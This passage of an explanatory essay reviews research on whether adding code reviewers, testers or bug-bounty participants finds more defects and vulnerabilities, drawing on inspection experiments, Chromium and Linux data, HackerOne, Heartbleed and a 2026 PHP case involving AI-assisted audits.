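Five testers working under a time limit found 71% more defects than one tester without a limit, who took about as long as all five combined. Two time-limited testers found slightly more than the one, in less than half the time. Teams were also more consistent. Lone testers without a time limit found 4 to 18 defects, leaving out the best and worst 5%, while teams of five found 15 to 24.

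The experiment's set-up probably explains part of the advantage. More than half of the exercise grade depended on the number of defects reported, and the hours spent didn't count, so students without a time limit had an incentive to continue long after they had stopped finding much. A professional would probably have stopped earlier. The two groups also came from different years and worked under different conditions, and the second group's hours are self-reported. Mäntylä and Itkonen list the extra time as one possible cause of the gap, along with real differences in what people notice, the effect of a deadline, and people's tendency to miss defects in something they have looked at for hours. Their experiment can't separate these causes.

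The validity figures in the table also ignore duplicates, which soon outnumber all other reports as testers are added. Across the conditions the researchers studied, the tenth tester contributed about one new defect, one to four invalid reports, and five to ten reports of defects that others had already found. The researchers looked for the best team size using the *F-score*, an average of yield and validity that is high only when both are high. For the two-hour testers in the table, the F-score peaked at 17 people if duplicates did not count against the team, but at only five if a duplicate counted as much as an invalid report.

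Splitting review time among more people becomes less attractive when each needs time to understand the work first. Mäntylä, Petersen and Pfahl, who devised the four-defect example, also looked at inspection data with a budget of 125 minutes. Two readers sharing the time found more defects than one who had all of it, but one reader found more once preparation time counted against the budget. If each reader needed 30 minutes to prepare, for instance, one would have 95 minutes left to find defects, while two would have only 65 between them.

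Dividing the budget among more people can also force each of them to read faster. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, studied the effect of review speed in two data sets of 371 and 246 programs. The programmers used the Personal Software Process, in which developers record their work in detail and check it themselves before testing. Those who read at 200 lines an hour or slower found more than half of the defects in their code, and speed still mattered after the researchers allowed for differences in ability. According to Mäntylä and Itkonen's account of the study, the slowest readers found 56% to 66% of the defects, while those who read more than 800 lines an hour found 29% to 33%.

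Four readings at 800 lines an hour take as long as one at 200. If each fast reading found 31% of the defects independently, and all defects were equally hard to find, four would find 77%, far more than one slow reading. But the average would also be 31% if half of the defects were invisible at that speed and a fast reader had a 62% chance of finding each of the others. Four fast readers would then find only 49%, fewer than one slow reader. Kemerer and Paulk's data don't show which case is closer to the truth. Their programmers were also checking their own code, so a reviewer new to the code might need a different pace.

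### When another reviewer is worth the cost

Boodoo and colleagues tried to work out the best team size from the cost of missing a defect. They used data from 16 professional programmers who had separately inspected an 18-page design for a shop's sales system. The design was in UML, a standard notation for drawing a program's structure, and contained 19 known defects, some planted and some that arose while the researchers prepared it. They combined the individual results to simulate every possible team of 2 to 15 people.

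Their measure is the share of later costs that an inspection saves:

saving = p × (1 − e / L)

Here p is the share of defects that the team finds, e is the inspection time per defect found, and L is the time it would take to find and fix a defect later, for instance during testing. Suppose two inspectors spend 20 and 40 minutes and together find ten of the 19 defects, so e is 6 minutes. If L is 30 minutes, the saving is 10/19 × (1 − 6/30), or 42%. The team has spent 60 minutes to avoid 300 minutes of later work, and the 240 minutes saved are 42% of the 570 minutes it would have taken to find and fix all 19 defects later.

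This saving grows with each added reviewer as long as the new defects that person finds would take more time to deal with later than the person spends reviewing now. Among the two-hour testers of the text editor, the fifth added 1.9 new defects, the tenth about one, and the 41st 0.3. To justify their time, a missed defect would have to take about one hour, two hours and nearly seven hours, respectively, to deal with later.

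The researchers didn't know L for the sales system, so they tried values from 1 to 20 times the average time that a single inspector took to find a defect. These are some of the resulting team sizes, leaving aside the time needed to fix what the inspection finds:

| Later cost of a defect, as a multiple of the time to find it in inspection | Best team size, no meeting | With a 1-hour meeting | With a 2-hour meeting |
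|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| 7 | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| 9 | 13 | 11 | 9 |
| 13 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Boodoo and colleagues simulated teams of up to 15 reviewers, so the best size in the bottom row may be above 15. Even in the version of the model that counts repair time, two reviewers were best only if a missed defect cost less than four times as much to deal with later. They consider a ratio that low unrealistic and reject the advice to use only two reviewers.

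Their model leaves out some of the reasons for that advice. It includes the cost of time spent in meetings but assumes that meetings neither add nor lose defects, while Halling and Biffl found that they lose more than they add. It also omits the costs of false alarms and of delays in scheduling meetings, and it treats all defects as equally costly. The 16 programmers had never taken part in an inspection, and more practised reviewers might each find enough defects for a smaller team to be sufficient. The rule behind the table is more useful than the team sizes in it if an organisation knows roughly what its missed defects cost.

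Large meetings also waste time, because only two people can really interact at once. Lawrence Votta, one of the researchers behind the Lucent experiment, had observed inspection meetings and estimated that 15 people in a two-hour meeting would lose about 11 person-hours. Boodoo and colleagues suggest having many people read the work but only a few of them meet. Somebody at the meeting would then have to speak up for defects found by reviewers who aren't there.

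## Do code changes with more reviewers turn out to have fewer defects?

In Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, files that more people had reviewed were more likely to contain a vulnerability. Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues (2014) found this in *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities*, when they tested Linus's law on 159,254 code reviews and 667 vulnerabilities discovered after release. They had far more data than Lucent's 88 inspections provided, but their result is much harder to interpret because Chromium's developers decided who reviewed what, whereas Siy chose the number of reviewers at Lucent at random.

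### Reviewers and vulnerabilities in Chromium

According to *Large-Scale Analysis of Modern Code Review Practices and Software Security* (Thompson, 2017), the researchers studied one release of the browser and labelled a file vulnerable if developers later had to fix it because of a publicly catalogued vulnerability. For each file, they recorded the number of reviews and reviewers, the number of listed reviewers who took no part, and the share of reviews with at least three reviewers. To measure security experience, they recorded whether the reviewers had previously taken part in reviews of vulnerability fixes.

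Vulnerable files had more reviews and more reviewers, and they still had more reviewers after the researchers controlled for file size. Files were less likely to be vulnerable if people with security experience had reviewed them.

Far more people can review a file over its lifetime than read any one change to it. If developers edit a file every week and a different colleague checks each edit, the file will soon have dozens of reviewers, even though only one person reviewed each edit. Each edit is also another chance to introduce a vulnerability. Frequent editing can't fully explain why vulnerable files had more reviewers, though, because according to Thompson they also had more reviewers per review.

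People listed as reviewers also don't necessarily read the code. The student project log Software Archeology @ RIT (2014) reports that about 59.9% of the Chromium reviews it examined had one reviewer who did not participate, even though many reviews had only one reviewer.

### How risky changes make reviewers look harmful

The most serious problem is that developers ask for more reviewers when a change worries them. Suppose a project makes 800 routine changes, of which 5% contain a defect, and 200 risky changes, of which 40% do. Each reviewer has a 50% chance of finding any given defect, independently of other reviewers, so adding a second reviewer halves the number of defects missed. The developers can tell which changes are risky, and they get a second reviewer for 80% of the risky changes and 10% of the routine ones.

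| Kind of change | Reviewers | Changes | With a defect | Defect escapes review | Escapes as a share of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 1 | 720 | 36 | 18 | 2.5% |
| Routine | 2 | 80 | 4 | 1 | 1.25% |
| Risky | 1 | 40 | 16 | 8 | 20% |
| Risky | 2 | 160 | 64 | 16 | 10% |
| All | 1 | 760 | 52 | 26 | 3.4% |
| All | 2 | 240 | 68 | 17 | 7.1% |

The second reviewer halves the defect rate for both kinds of change, but appears to double it in the bottom two rows because of *confounding by difficulty*. Two thirds of the changes with two reviewers are risky, compared with about 5% of those with one.

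Comparing risky changes only with other risky changes would fix this, but researchers rarely know which changes are risky and have to use a rough indicator, such as file size. Suppose the indicator correctly classifies three quarters of risky changes and three quarters of routine ones. Among changes classified as risky, 5.0% of those with one reviewer and 8.8% of those with two end up with a defect. Among changes classified as routine, the figures are 2.8% and 4.8%. The second reviewer still looks harmful in both groups, even though the researchers have tried to control for risk.

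File size is an indicator of this kind, but probably not a very good one, since a short file that checks passwords can be more dangerous than a long one full of button labels. Meneely and colleagues could therefore have got their result even if every extra reviewer helped. Their finding about security experience is more convincing. Projects presumably send their most security-minded reviewers to sensitive code, which should make those reviewers look less effective than they are, yet the files they reviewed were less likely to be vulnerable.

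Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, used more indicators. They reanalysed data on Qt, a toolkit for building programs with graphical interfaces, in which McIntosh and colleagues had earlier linked poor review to more defects after release, and repeated the analysis on Chrome. Their models accounted for each directory's size, its number of authors, how much of its code had changed and how many defects developers had already fixed there.

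With these included, measures of review such as the length of discussion added little to the model. Dropping all the review measures lowered the share of variation the model explained from 62% to 61% for one Qt release and from 66% to 64% for the next. The review measures that seemed to matter also changed from release to release.

Those models left out the number of reviewers, but Krutauz and colleagues included it when they fitted a *Bayesian network*, a diagram that connects each measure to those it directly depends on. No review measure was directly connected to defects after release. Directories where many changes were approved only by the person who wrote them also had more reviewers and more earlier defects. These are probably busy parts of the program where things often go wrong, since too little review and too many reviewers are unlikely to both cause defects in the same places.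 Chrome requires review for every change, so the analysis had few unreviewed changes for comparison and doesn't show that review is useless.

### Reviews that caught a vulnerability and reviews that missed one

Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, avoided part of the problem by studying only changes that contained a vulnerability, so risky changes couldn't look worse just because they were more likely to contain one.

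Their data came from Chromium OS, an operating system built around a web browser. They searched 404,878 reviews for 105 words such as "overflow" and "unsafe", inspected 1,337 promising comments, and found 516 reviews that had caught a vulnerability. To find reviews that had missed one, they took 239 security defects from the project's bug tracker and traced the faulty lines back to 374 changes that reviewers had approved.

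They compared successful and unsuccessful reviews using logistic regression, without matching each successful review to a similar unsuccessful one. Logistic regression estimates how each factor changes the odds of catching the vulnerability when the other factors stay the same. An *odds ratio* above 1 means the odds rise with the factor. For example, the ratio of 4.55 for bug fixes would raise a 50% chance of catching the vulnerability to 82%.

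| Factor | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| The change fixes a bug | 4.55 |
| Reviewer's share of all earlier reviews of the file | 1.83 |
| Complexity of the file | 1.12 |
| **Number of reviewers** | **1.04, not significant** |
| Length of the review | 1.01 |
| Earlier reviews between the same author and reviewer | 1.01 |
| Reviewer's total number of past reviews | 0.99 |
| Number of review comments | 0.98 |
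| Number of earlier changes to the file | 0.97 |
| Number of directories that the change affects | 0.76 |

The factors have different units, so a ratio further from 1 doesn't necessarily mean a more important factor. The number of directories best separated the two groups, perhaps because a change that is spread across a program is hard to follow. Reviewers did better on files they had often reviewed before, but those who had done the most reviews overall did worse. Paul and colleagues suggest fatigue or haste as possible reasons. Finding a vulnerability may lengthen a review, rather than the reverse, because the author has to fix it.

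The estimate shows almost no effect from the number of reviewers. Its p-value of 0.67 implies that the true odds ratio probably lies between about 0.87 and 1.25. If reviewers miss defects independently, the ratio should be much higher. When one reviewer detects a defect with probability p, adding a second should multiply the odds of detection by (2 − p)/(1 − p), which is always more than 2. Even a third reviewer should raise the odds by at least half.

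Correlated misses can account for some of this shortfall, as can reviewers who are listed but don't read the code. Confounding probably contributes too, since vulnerabilities differ in how hard they are to spot, and developers may call in more people when the code is difficult. The regression included the complexity of the file and the spread of the change, but not the type of vulnerability, which made a large difference:

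| Type of vulnerability | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to release a resource properly | 71 | 4 |
| Race condition (the result depends on which process acts first) | 73 | 10 |
| Failing to check input | 9 | 72 |
| Failing to control access | 8 | 58 |
| Using a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |

Paul and colleagues observe that reviewers tended to catch vulnerabilities they could recognise from a few lines of code, and to miss those that required running the program or understanding more of it. The missing check for negative amounts in the bank-transfer function is a failure to check input, a type of vulnerability that reviewers missed eight times as often as they caught.

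These counts are not detection probabilities, because the researchers gathered the two groups in different ways. To find the vulnerabilities that reviewers caught, they searched for particular words, including the names of some functions that programmers know to be dangerous. So it is unsurprising that all 53 vulnerabilities from the use of dangerous functions were among those that reviewers caught. The data also omit vulnerabilities that nobody has noticed yet.

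### Projects that review more of their changes

Thompson compared 2,881 GitHub projects, which had 354,548 pull requests in total. The outcome was the number of issues, which are problems and requests that people file with a project. A neural network estimated what share of the issues concerned security. A pull request counted as unreviewed if its author merged it without any discussion.

After Thompson controlled for projects' size, age, popularity, number of contributors and activity, ten additional unreviewed pull requests were associated with 3.0% more issues and 1.7% more security issues. The number of people who commented on a project's typical pull request was not significantly related to either outcome. However, that number was zero or one in at least three quarters of the projects, so the comparison is mostly between no commenter and one, and offers little evidence about a second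 or third.

Projects with one more comment on specific lines of their typical pull request had 9% fewer issues, but not fewer security issues. At least three quarters of projects had no such comments on their typical pull request, so this result depends on an unusual minority.

Projects that review everything may also be better run in other ways. Thompson therefore looked for projects that had suddenly begun to review more, and compared them with 1,576 that had continued to review less than a quarter of their changes. In 102 projects, the share had risen from under 25% to between 50% and 75%. The model predicted these numbers of security issues in the later period:

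| Security issues in the earlier period | Little review throughout | Review rose to 50–75% of changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 11.7 |
| 10 | 8.5 | 13.1 |
| 50 | 33.7 | 21.1 |
| 100 | 187.7 | 38.2 |

Projects with many security issues seem to have benefited a lot from review, but the average project started with only about 13, and at that level those that took up review had more issues afterwards. Thompson suspected that some of the comparison projects were becoming less active, which would have made review look less effective than it was. Thompson also found no significant effect on security issues in another 42 projects, where the share of reviewed changes had risen to at least 75%. If review caused the improvement in the first group, we would expect these projects to improve at least as much, though 42 may be too few to show it.

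These results suggest that some review is better than none, at least for projects with a poor security record. They don't show that several reviewers are better than one.

### What happens after a reviewer raises a concern

Reporting a defect is of little use unless somebody acts on the report. Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Effective Secure Code Reviews*, studied what became of such reports in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and PHP, a programming language for websites. From 135,560 review comments, they used software to pick out the 6,146 most likely to be relevant, read those, and identified 188 security concerns in OpenSSL and 123 in PHP. They could follow all but two of them:

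| Outcome | OpenSSL | PHP |
|---|---|---|
| Author fixed the problem in the same pull request | 70 | 45 |
| Author tried to fix it, but the project did not accept the change | 8 | 3 |
| Participants agreed to fix it in a separate change | 20 | 22 |
| Participants could not agree on what to do | 36 | 22 |
| Concern turned out to be mistaken | 25 | 10 |
| Participants accepted the code as a design choice | 24 | 8 |
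| Nobody responded | 5 | 11 |

Only 37% of the concerns in each project led to a fix in the same pull request. Some of the fixes left for separate changes were presumably made, though the researchers couldn't confirm that all of them were. People could not agree on 58 concerns, and in 23 of those cases the project merged the code with no sign that anyone had dealt with the problem. In one OpenSSL review, the author and several reviewers agreed that a concern about checking certificates was valid but disagreed about how to fix it, and the project merged the code unchanged. More reviewers did not make a fix more likely there, and may have made it harder to agree on one.

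Reviewers also raised few concerns about some common kinds of vulnerability. For example, memory-handling errors accounted for 21% of OpenSSL's published vulnerabilities and 29% of PHP's, but only about 4% and 3% of the concerns. We would expect this gap if reviewers tend to overlook such errors, because vulnerabilities they catch before release are never published. They may not be looking for security problems at all. *A security perspective on code review* (di Biase and colleagues, 2016) reports that only 1% of reviewers' comments in Chromium dealt with security. Adding reviewers with the same habits will mostly produce more comments about other things.

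### When each reviewer relies on the others

Extra reviewers could also make each reviewer less careful. If two people share a review, each may skim the code, expecting the other to read it properly. Psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*, and it is the usual explanation for the bystander effect, in which people in a group are less likely to act than someone with sole responsibility. Thompson mentions it as a possible reason why Chromium's vulnerable files had more reviewers.

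Reviewers would have to become much less careful when sharing the work to cancel the benefit of extra readings. Suppose a lone reviewer has a 30% chance of finding a defect. Two reviewers who miss defects independently do better unless sharing the work reduces each one's chance to about 16% or less, and four do better unless it reduces each one's chance to about 8.5% or less. However, a reviewer who doesn't open the file has no chance of finding the defect, and Chromium's records suggest that this may not be rare.

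The best evidence that reviewers wait for one another comes from a randomised trial at Meta, reported in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023). Authors of code changes at Meta can ask a whole team for a review without naming anyone. The trial covered 12,500 authors. When authors in one half sent a request to a team, software also assigned one person, chosen at random from the three it ranked most suitable. Requests from the other half went only to the team, as before.

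Naming an individual reviewer cut the time in review by 11.6%. The time reviewers spent looking at each change did not differ significantly, so they don't appear to have rushed. One developer worried that the people assigned would neglect their other reviews, but changes that already had a named reviewer did not slow down significantly. Meta then adopted the system for all changes that authors send only to a team.

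The result fits the idea that team members had been leaving reviews to one another, although a personal request may simply be harder to overlook than a message to a group. The trial measured speed and did not count defects, so it does not show whether the named reviewers caught more errors than whoever would eventually have volunteered. It also did not compare one reader with several, because a change at Meta needs only one reviewer's approval, and a request to a team of ten may still be read by only one person.

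## Do many eyes find the vulnerabilities in open-source software?

Chromium's review records list the people whom developers asked to check a change. Linus's law covers a much larger group, because anyone can read an open-source project's code and report problems. But nobody records who has read a public file, so researchers have counted people whose involvement is recorded in other ways, such as those who edit the code, report a vulnerability or collect a reward for reporting one.

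The effect of those people is also hard to measure, because the number of known vulnerabilities rises both when code is worse and when people search it harder. Suppose one file contains ten vulnerabilities and its few readers have found one, while another contains four and its many readers have found three. Once developers fix the known vulnerabilities, the second file is much safer, with one left instead of nine. Yet public records list three vulnerabilities for the second file and only one for the first.

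### Files that many developers have changed

Andrew Meneely, who later led the Chromium study, tested the law with Laurie Williams in *Secure open source collaboration* (2009). They counted how many developers had changed each file in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. Files that nine or more developers had changed were 16 times as likely to have a known vulnerability as the rest. Their 2010 replication added newly discovered Linux vulnerabilities and two more projects, the programming language PHP and Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic. In all three projects, files that six or more developers had changed were at least four times as likely to have a known vulnerability as the rest.

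Meneely's 2011 dissertation, *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, explains how the researchers got these figures. They used version control logs, which record who changed each file and when, from the 16 months before the Linux release and the 24 months before the other two. They then traced vulnerabilities reported after each release, up to February 2010, to the files that developers had to patch.

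| | Linux kernel | PHP | Wireshark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 557 | 84 | 19 |
| Files changed in the period | 10,454 | 776 | 2,541 |
| Files with a known vulnerability | 284 | 44 | 67 |
| Share of these among roughly the top tenth of files by number of developers | 53.0% | 63.4% | 57.6% |
| Share of these among roughly the top tenth of files by number of changes | 54.8% | 60.5% | 38.5% |

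In the kernel, 44% of files with nine or more developers had a known vulnerability, compared with about 3% of the others. But few files had that many developers, and more than 90% of the vulnerable files had fewer than nine.

None of this is good evidence about reviewing. Developers who change a file can introduce vulnerabilities. The log also lists anyone who corrected one line without looking at the rest as a developer of the file, but omits anyone who read all of it and changed nothing. Vulnerable Linux files had an average of 5.0 developers and 14.2 changes, compared with 2.2 and 4.0 for the other files, so the two groups differed more in the number of changes than in the number of developers.

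The last two rows of the table support the same conclusion. For Linux and PHP, picking the files with the most changes would find vulnerable files about as well as picking those with the most developers. Picking by number of developers was clearly better only for Wireshark, partly because it selected about a third more files.

Meneely and Williams thought that too many developers might make a file worse, but they also reported a result that they took as support for Raymond. Files were more likely to be vulnerable if the people who changed them came from groups that otherwise did not work together, and the researchers reasoned that these groups were failing to share their perspectives. That may be so, but several separate groups are most likely to work on the same file when much of the program depends on it. Such a file probably changes often, and attackers and security researchers have good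 reason to study it.

### Flaws found by tools, and the time it takes to fix a bug

*Linus's Law* (Favato, Ishitani and colleagues, 2019) avoided the problem of unequal searching by using static analysis tools, which check code automatically without running it. In seven popular Java projects, files that more people had changed tended to have more flaws. In almost a hundred Python projects, the paper used the number of *forks*, the copies of a project that people make on GitHub, as a proxy for the number of developers. It found no correlation between forks and flaws, and concluded that its results gave no evidence for the law.

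The tools search every file equally hard, but they recognise only certain patterns. A tool would probably not flag the bank-transfer function, because nothing in the code indicates that amounts must be positive. Forks are also a poor measure of attention, since anyone can make one by clicking a button.

Datta, Sarkar and colleagues (2014), in *How many eyeballs does a bug need?*, tested the other half of the law, that somebody in a large crowd will quickly know the fix. They studied 1,016 bugs in Android, Google's phone operating system, and the 73 developers responsible for them. They linked two developers if both had been responsible for similar bugs. Developers with more links resolved their bugs faster, by about 3.3 days per link, compared with an average resolution time of 69 days. Developers who connected otherwise separate parts of the network took longer, but the evidence for this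 is weak because the estimated effect was only 1.7 times its standard error.

Someone had already reported all of these bugs, so the study can't show whether more people would find more of them. The study also excluded every bug that took more than a year to resolve, on the assumption that it had not attracted much attention, though those bugs would be the strongest evidence against the law.

### Who reports vulnerabilities

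*Who are Vulnerability Reporters?* (Alexopoulos, Meneely and colleagues, 2021) collected the names credited with reporting 4,756 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, PHP, the Apache web server and Mozilla's software, including the Firefox browser. It identified 2,193 reporters, of whom 2,060 were individuals and the rest were teams or organisations.

| Project | Individual reporters | How concentrated the reports are | Share of vulnerabilities that earned a reward (low and high estimates) |
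|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla | 917 | 22% of reporters made 78% of reports | 27–55% |
| Linux kernel | 790 | 28% made 72% | 0–2% |
| PHP | 277 | 30% made 70% | 22–33% |
| Apache | 160 | 41% made 59% | 6% |

A fairly small group therefore finds most of the vulnerabilities, but the others add a good deal. In Linux, the less productive 72% of reporters made 28% of the reports, or about 570 people with roughly one report each. The remaining 220 or so made six or seven each. In both Linux and Mozilla, roughly half of the reporters in any year had never reported a vulnerability there before.

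The regular reporters might have found some of those 28% anyway, a little later. Credit goes to the first person to report a vulnerability, so the data do not show how often a second person was about to report the same one. They also leave out everyone who searched and found nothing. If 570 of 600 people who looked at the kernel found something, outsiders are very good at this, but if 100,000 looked, most found nothing. Without knowing how many people looked, nobody can calculate how likely the crowd is to detect a vulnerability.

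The most productive reporters tend to specialise. Of the 18 who had reported more than 20 Linux vulnerabilities, 13 concentrated on one broad type, usually failures of security measures such as permissions and encryption. In Mozilla, 21 of 49 did so, most often on errors in handling memory. Alexopoulos and colleagues suspect that many of the memory specialists run *fuzzers*, programs that feed software huge numbers of odd inputs until it crashes. Someone who reports fifty vulnerabilities this way has used a lot of computer time but may not have read much code.

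Specialists also rarely move between projects. Only 83 of the more than 2,000 people who reported vulnerabilities did so in two or more of the four projects. Even among four of the best-known open-source projects, then, the total number of people who look for vulnerabilities is a poor guide to how many examine any one program.

Most people who reported vulnerabilities were not otherwise involved in the projects, and only 35% had ever changed the code of any of the four. This is some support for opening the work to outsiders, since a company that has only its own developers review the code gives up most of this group. Insiders reported a third of Mozilla's vulnerabilities, but less than a tenth of those in the other projects.

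### What bug bounties show

A *bug bounty program* pays outsiders for the vulnerabilities they report, and so leaves a better record of who took part. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public programs on HackerOne, a platform that runs them for other organisations. Their data cover rewards paid from the platform's launch in December 2013 to February 2016. If h is the number of researchers who took part in a program, the number of rewarded bugs grew roughly as

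h¹·¹⁰

The exponent here is 1.10, so a program with twice as many researchers would find 2¹·¹⁰, or about 2.14, times as many bugs, compared with exactly twice as many if the exponent were 1. If a program with 100 researchers found 200 bugs, one with 200 researchers would find about 429, an average of 2.14 each instead of 2. The exponent is uncertain by about 0.03, so the multiplier is between 2.10 and 2.19.

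This is a surprising result, because the formula for nominal teams predicts diminishing returns, and Mäntylä and Itkonen's testers showed them.

Individual researchers on HackerOne did run out of vulnerabilities they could find in a single program. The frequency of a researcher's kth find in the same program fell as k⁻¹·⁸⁵, so for every 100 first finds there were about 28 second finds and only one or two tenth finds. When Maillart and colleagues counted each researcher's finds across all programs, the decline was much slower, at about 48 second finds and nine tenth finds for every 100 first finds. They infer that each person has a particular set of skills and soon finds whatever those skills can uncover in one piece of software. They advise organisations to spend money on recruiting new people instead of trying to keep those who have done well.

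That is a reasonable reading, but researchers also stop because they have better prospects elsewhere. In an average month, each newly launched program was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to every existing one. Rewards for later finds rose on average, but not enough to offset their rarity, so moving on usually offered a better expected return. A steep decline in a researcher's finds could therefore mean that the person's skills were exhausted, or that they had left for a new program with plenty of easy bugs. An organisation that raised its rewards enough might get more reports from the researchers it already had.

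The exponent is even harder to interpret, because it comes from comparing different programs. Nobody doubled the number of researchers in one program and watched what happened. Imagine three programs in which half of the researchers would be enough to find everything that anyone can find:

| Bugs that can be found | Researchers who take part | Bugs found | Bugs found if half had stayed away |
|---|---|---|---|
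| 100 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 214 | 100 | 214 | 214 |
| 459 | 200 | 459 | 459 |

These programs fit an exponent of 1.10 exactly, although the extra researchers contribute nothing. The pattern requires only that programs with more bugs attract more people.

Some of the things that attract researchers to a bounty program probably also increase the number of bugs each one finds. A company with a hundred websites has more bugs than one with a single app, and gives researchers more to try. High rewards bring in more people and also persuade each of them to search for longer. Popularity could work in a similar way, since finding a bug in a famous product does more for a researcher's reputation. In Maillart and colleagues' regression, companies with more web traffic and higher average rewards received more reports per month. Outside bounty programs, Ruohonen and Ramadan (2025), in *The Popularity Hypothesis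 in Software Security*, examined nearly 400,000 PHP packages and found that those with reported vulnerabilities were generally more popular than those without.

More researchers could also produce more finds because a larger group is more likely to include a few exceptional people. Most people who find anything in a program find very few bugs, and a handful find dozens. For every 43 people with more than three finds in a program, about one has more than thirty. A small program may never attract anyone like that, while a large one can expect several. If this explains the high exponent, the crowd is useful mainly for finding experts whom the organisation could not have picked out beforehand.

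At most, the bounty data show that returns did not visibly collapse as programs grew. This is some evidence that the programs had not run out of findable bugs, since a project that had would be unlikely to keep paying newcomers for them. HackerOne could get a much better answer by randomly varying the number of researchers it invites to similar programs.

### Heartbleed and the readers who weren't there

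In April 2014, a vulnerability called Heartbleed became public in OpenSSL, the encryption library whose reviews Charoenwet and colleagues later studied. A computer using OpenSSL could send another a short message, state its length, and ask for it back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length, so an attacker could send a few bytes, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive those few bytes plus whatever came next in the other computer's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys.

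The faulty code had been public for about two years, and much of the web depended on it. Jim Zemlin, then head of the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, said that "the eyeballs weren't really looking" (quoted in Alexopoulos et al.).

More users do help find ordinary bugs, because people notice when a program crashes or gives a wrong answer. Heartbleed caused no such symptoms in normal use. Ordinary messages gave their true length, so the library worked correctly for everyone except an attacker, just as the transfer function works for every customer who never types a minus sign. A million more users would have made the vulnerability far more damaging but hardly any easier to find.

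In the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, n must count only the people who read the relevant code, who may be a tiny fraction of the users of widely used software. *Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow*, a page from the project behind the popular data-transfer tool curl, argues that few users ever read the code of any project, and that people tend to choose well-known software because others use it, expecting that somebody has already checked it. This resembles the diffusion of responsibility that may affect teams of reviewers, but users of open-source software may be relying on reviewers who don't exist.

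Heartbleed is a single case, and it became famous because the bug went unfound for so long. Vulnerabilities that a passing reader catches in the first week get little attention. So Heartbleed shows that wide use and public code don't guarantee readers, but we can't infer from it how often public code goes unread.

### The PHP vulnerabilities of October 2026

On 21 October 2026, PHP released emergency fixes for two critical vulnerabilities after audits that used AI models from OpenAI and Google. PHP runs on an estimated 70% of websites, and hundreds of sites went offline that day as companies and governments took precautions. OpenAI said that frontier AI had found the problem before attackers did (Constantin, *PHP2Shell*, 2026). Researchers at Calif, a security firm, had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to identify one of the two vulnerabilities (EconoTimes, *AI-Assisted Research Identified One of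 Two Critical PHP Flaws*, 2026).

PHP's developers already knew about one of the vulnerabilities that the new kind of search seemed to have discovered. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports a statement from the PHP Foundation that traces it to 2024, when PHP had its first external security audit in several years. The developers could not agree on what to do. The possible fixes threatened to break existing programs, let attackers overload servers in new ways, or require changes to many extensions that other people maintained.

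The security team made decisions by consensus and feared releasing the wrong fix. Nobody knew of a way for an attacker to use the flaw to run code on someone else's server, which would have made it urgent. The few developers who understood that part of PHP well enough had many other duties. Work on a fix stalled and restarted for months, until the AI companies' review in August 2026 gave everyone a reason to hurry. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* reports that researchers working with AI took two weeks to turn the two-year-old bug into working attacks.

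Someone had already noticed that vulnerability, and the new search proved how much harm it could do. At PHP, understanding the flaw and choosing a fix were both harder than finding it, whereas Torvalds considered finding a problem harder than understanding it. More reviewers who could confirm that something was wrong would have helped little, but one more person able to repair PHP's engine might have saved months.

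The Foundation traced only one of the two to 2024, so the existing pool of reviewers may well have missed the other until AI-assisted search found it. Both the 2024 audit and the 2026 review were also deliberate searches of PHP by outsiders, whereas Linus's law tends to suggest that users find flaws when they happen to be reading the code.

### What it costs to invite everyone

Somebody has to read the reports that an open call produces. Maillart and colleagues counted only bugs that earned a reward, so their growth curve leaves out duplicates and reports of vulnerabilities that did not exist. Both tend to increase as a crowd grows, as they did among Mäntylä and Itkonen's testers.

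A bounty program makes some of this worse. It usually pays only the first person to report a bug, so researchers have a reason to submit before they are sure, and anyone who reports the same bug later goes unpaid. A false report takes little effort and may earn a reward. Maillart and colleagues note that programs sometimes receive more submissions than they can handle, and suggest that managers lower the rewards while they catch up.

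Suppose maintainers need two hours on average to check a report. A project that receives 100 reports a year, of which 20 are genuine and new, spends 200 hours checking them, or ten for each vulnerability it learns about. Then the project becomes better known and receives 400 reports a year, of which 24 are genuine and new. Checking now takes 800 hours, so finding the four additional vulnerabilities takes 600 more hours, or 150 each. That could still be worthwhile if one of them is as serious as Heartbleed. But the hours come from the people who know the code best and also have to write the fixes, and at PHP their time was already the bottleneck.

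Language models could easily push a project in that direction. Someone who doesn't understand a program can have a model write a detailed, confident report about it within minutes, while the maintainer still has to trace the code to establish that the vulnerability isn't real. A long technical report used to be at least a sign that its author had put in some work. But a project can't refuse all reports written with AI, because the PHP case shows that some of them will be among the most important it receives.

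One defence is to require every reporter to demonstrate the problem. This moves the work of checking from the maintainers to the reporter, and it would stop most invented reports. The project must choose carefully how much to demand, because a reporter can often show that a program misbehaves long before anyone knows how to attack it. In 2024, nobody could have produced a working attack on the PHP flaw that caused the emergency two years later.

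## Do experts catch more than other reviewers?

Few developers understood the part of PHP that contained the two-year-old flaw. An organisation with code that few people understand will want experts, but "expert" can refer to several qualities that don't always go together. A programmer with twenty years of *experience* may never have worked on payments. One who has written or reviewed the bank's payment code has *code familiarity* and may remember that transfers of exactly 500 are free. Someone from the fraud department who has never seen that code may still have *defect knowledge* from watching customers try negative amounts elsewhere.

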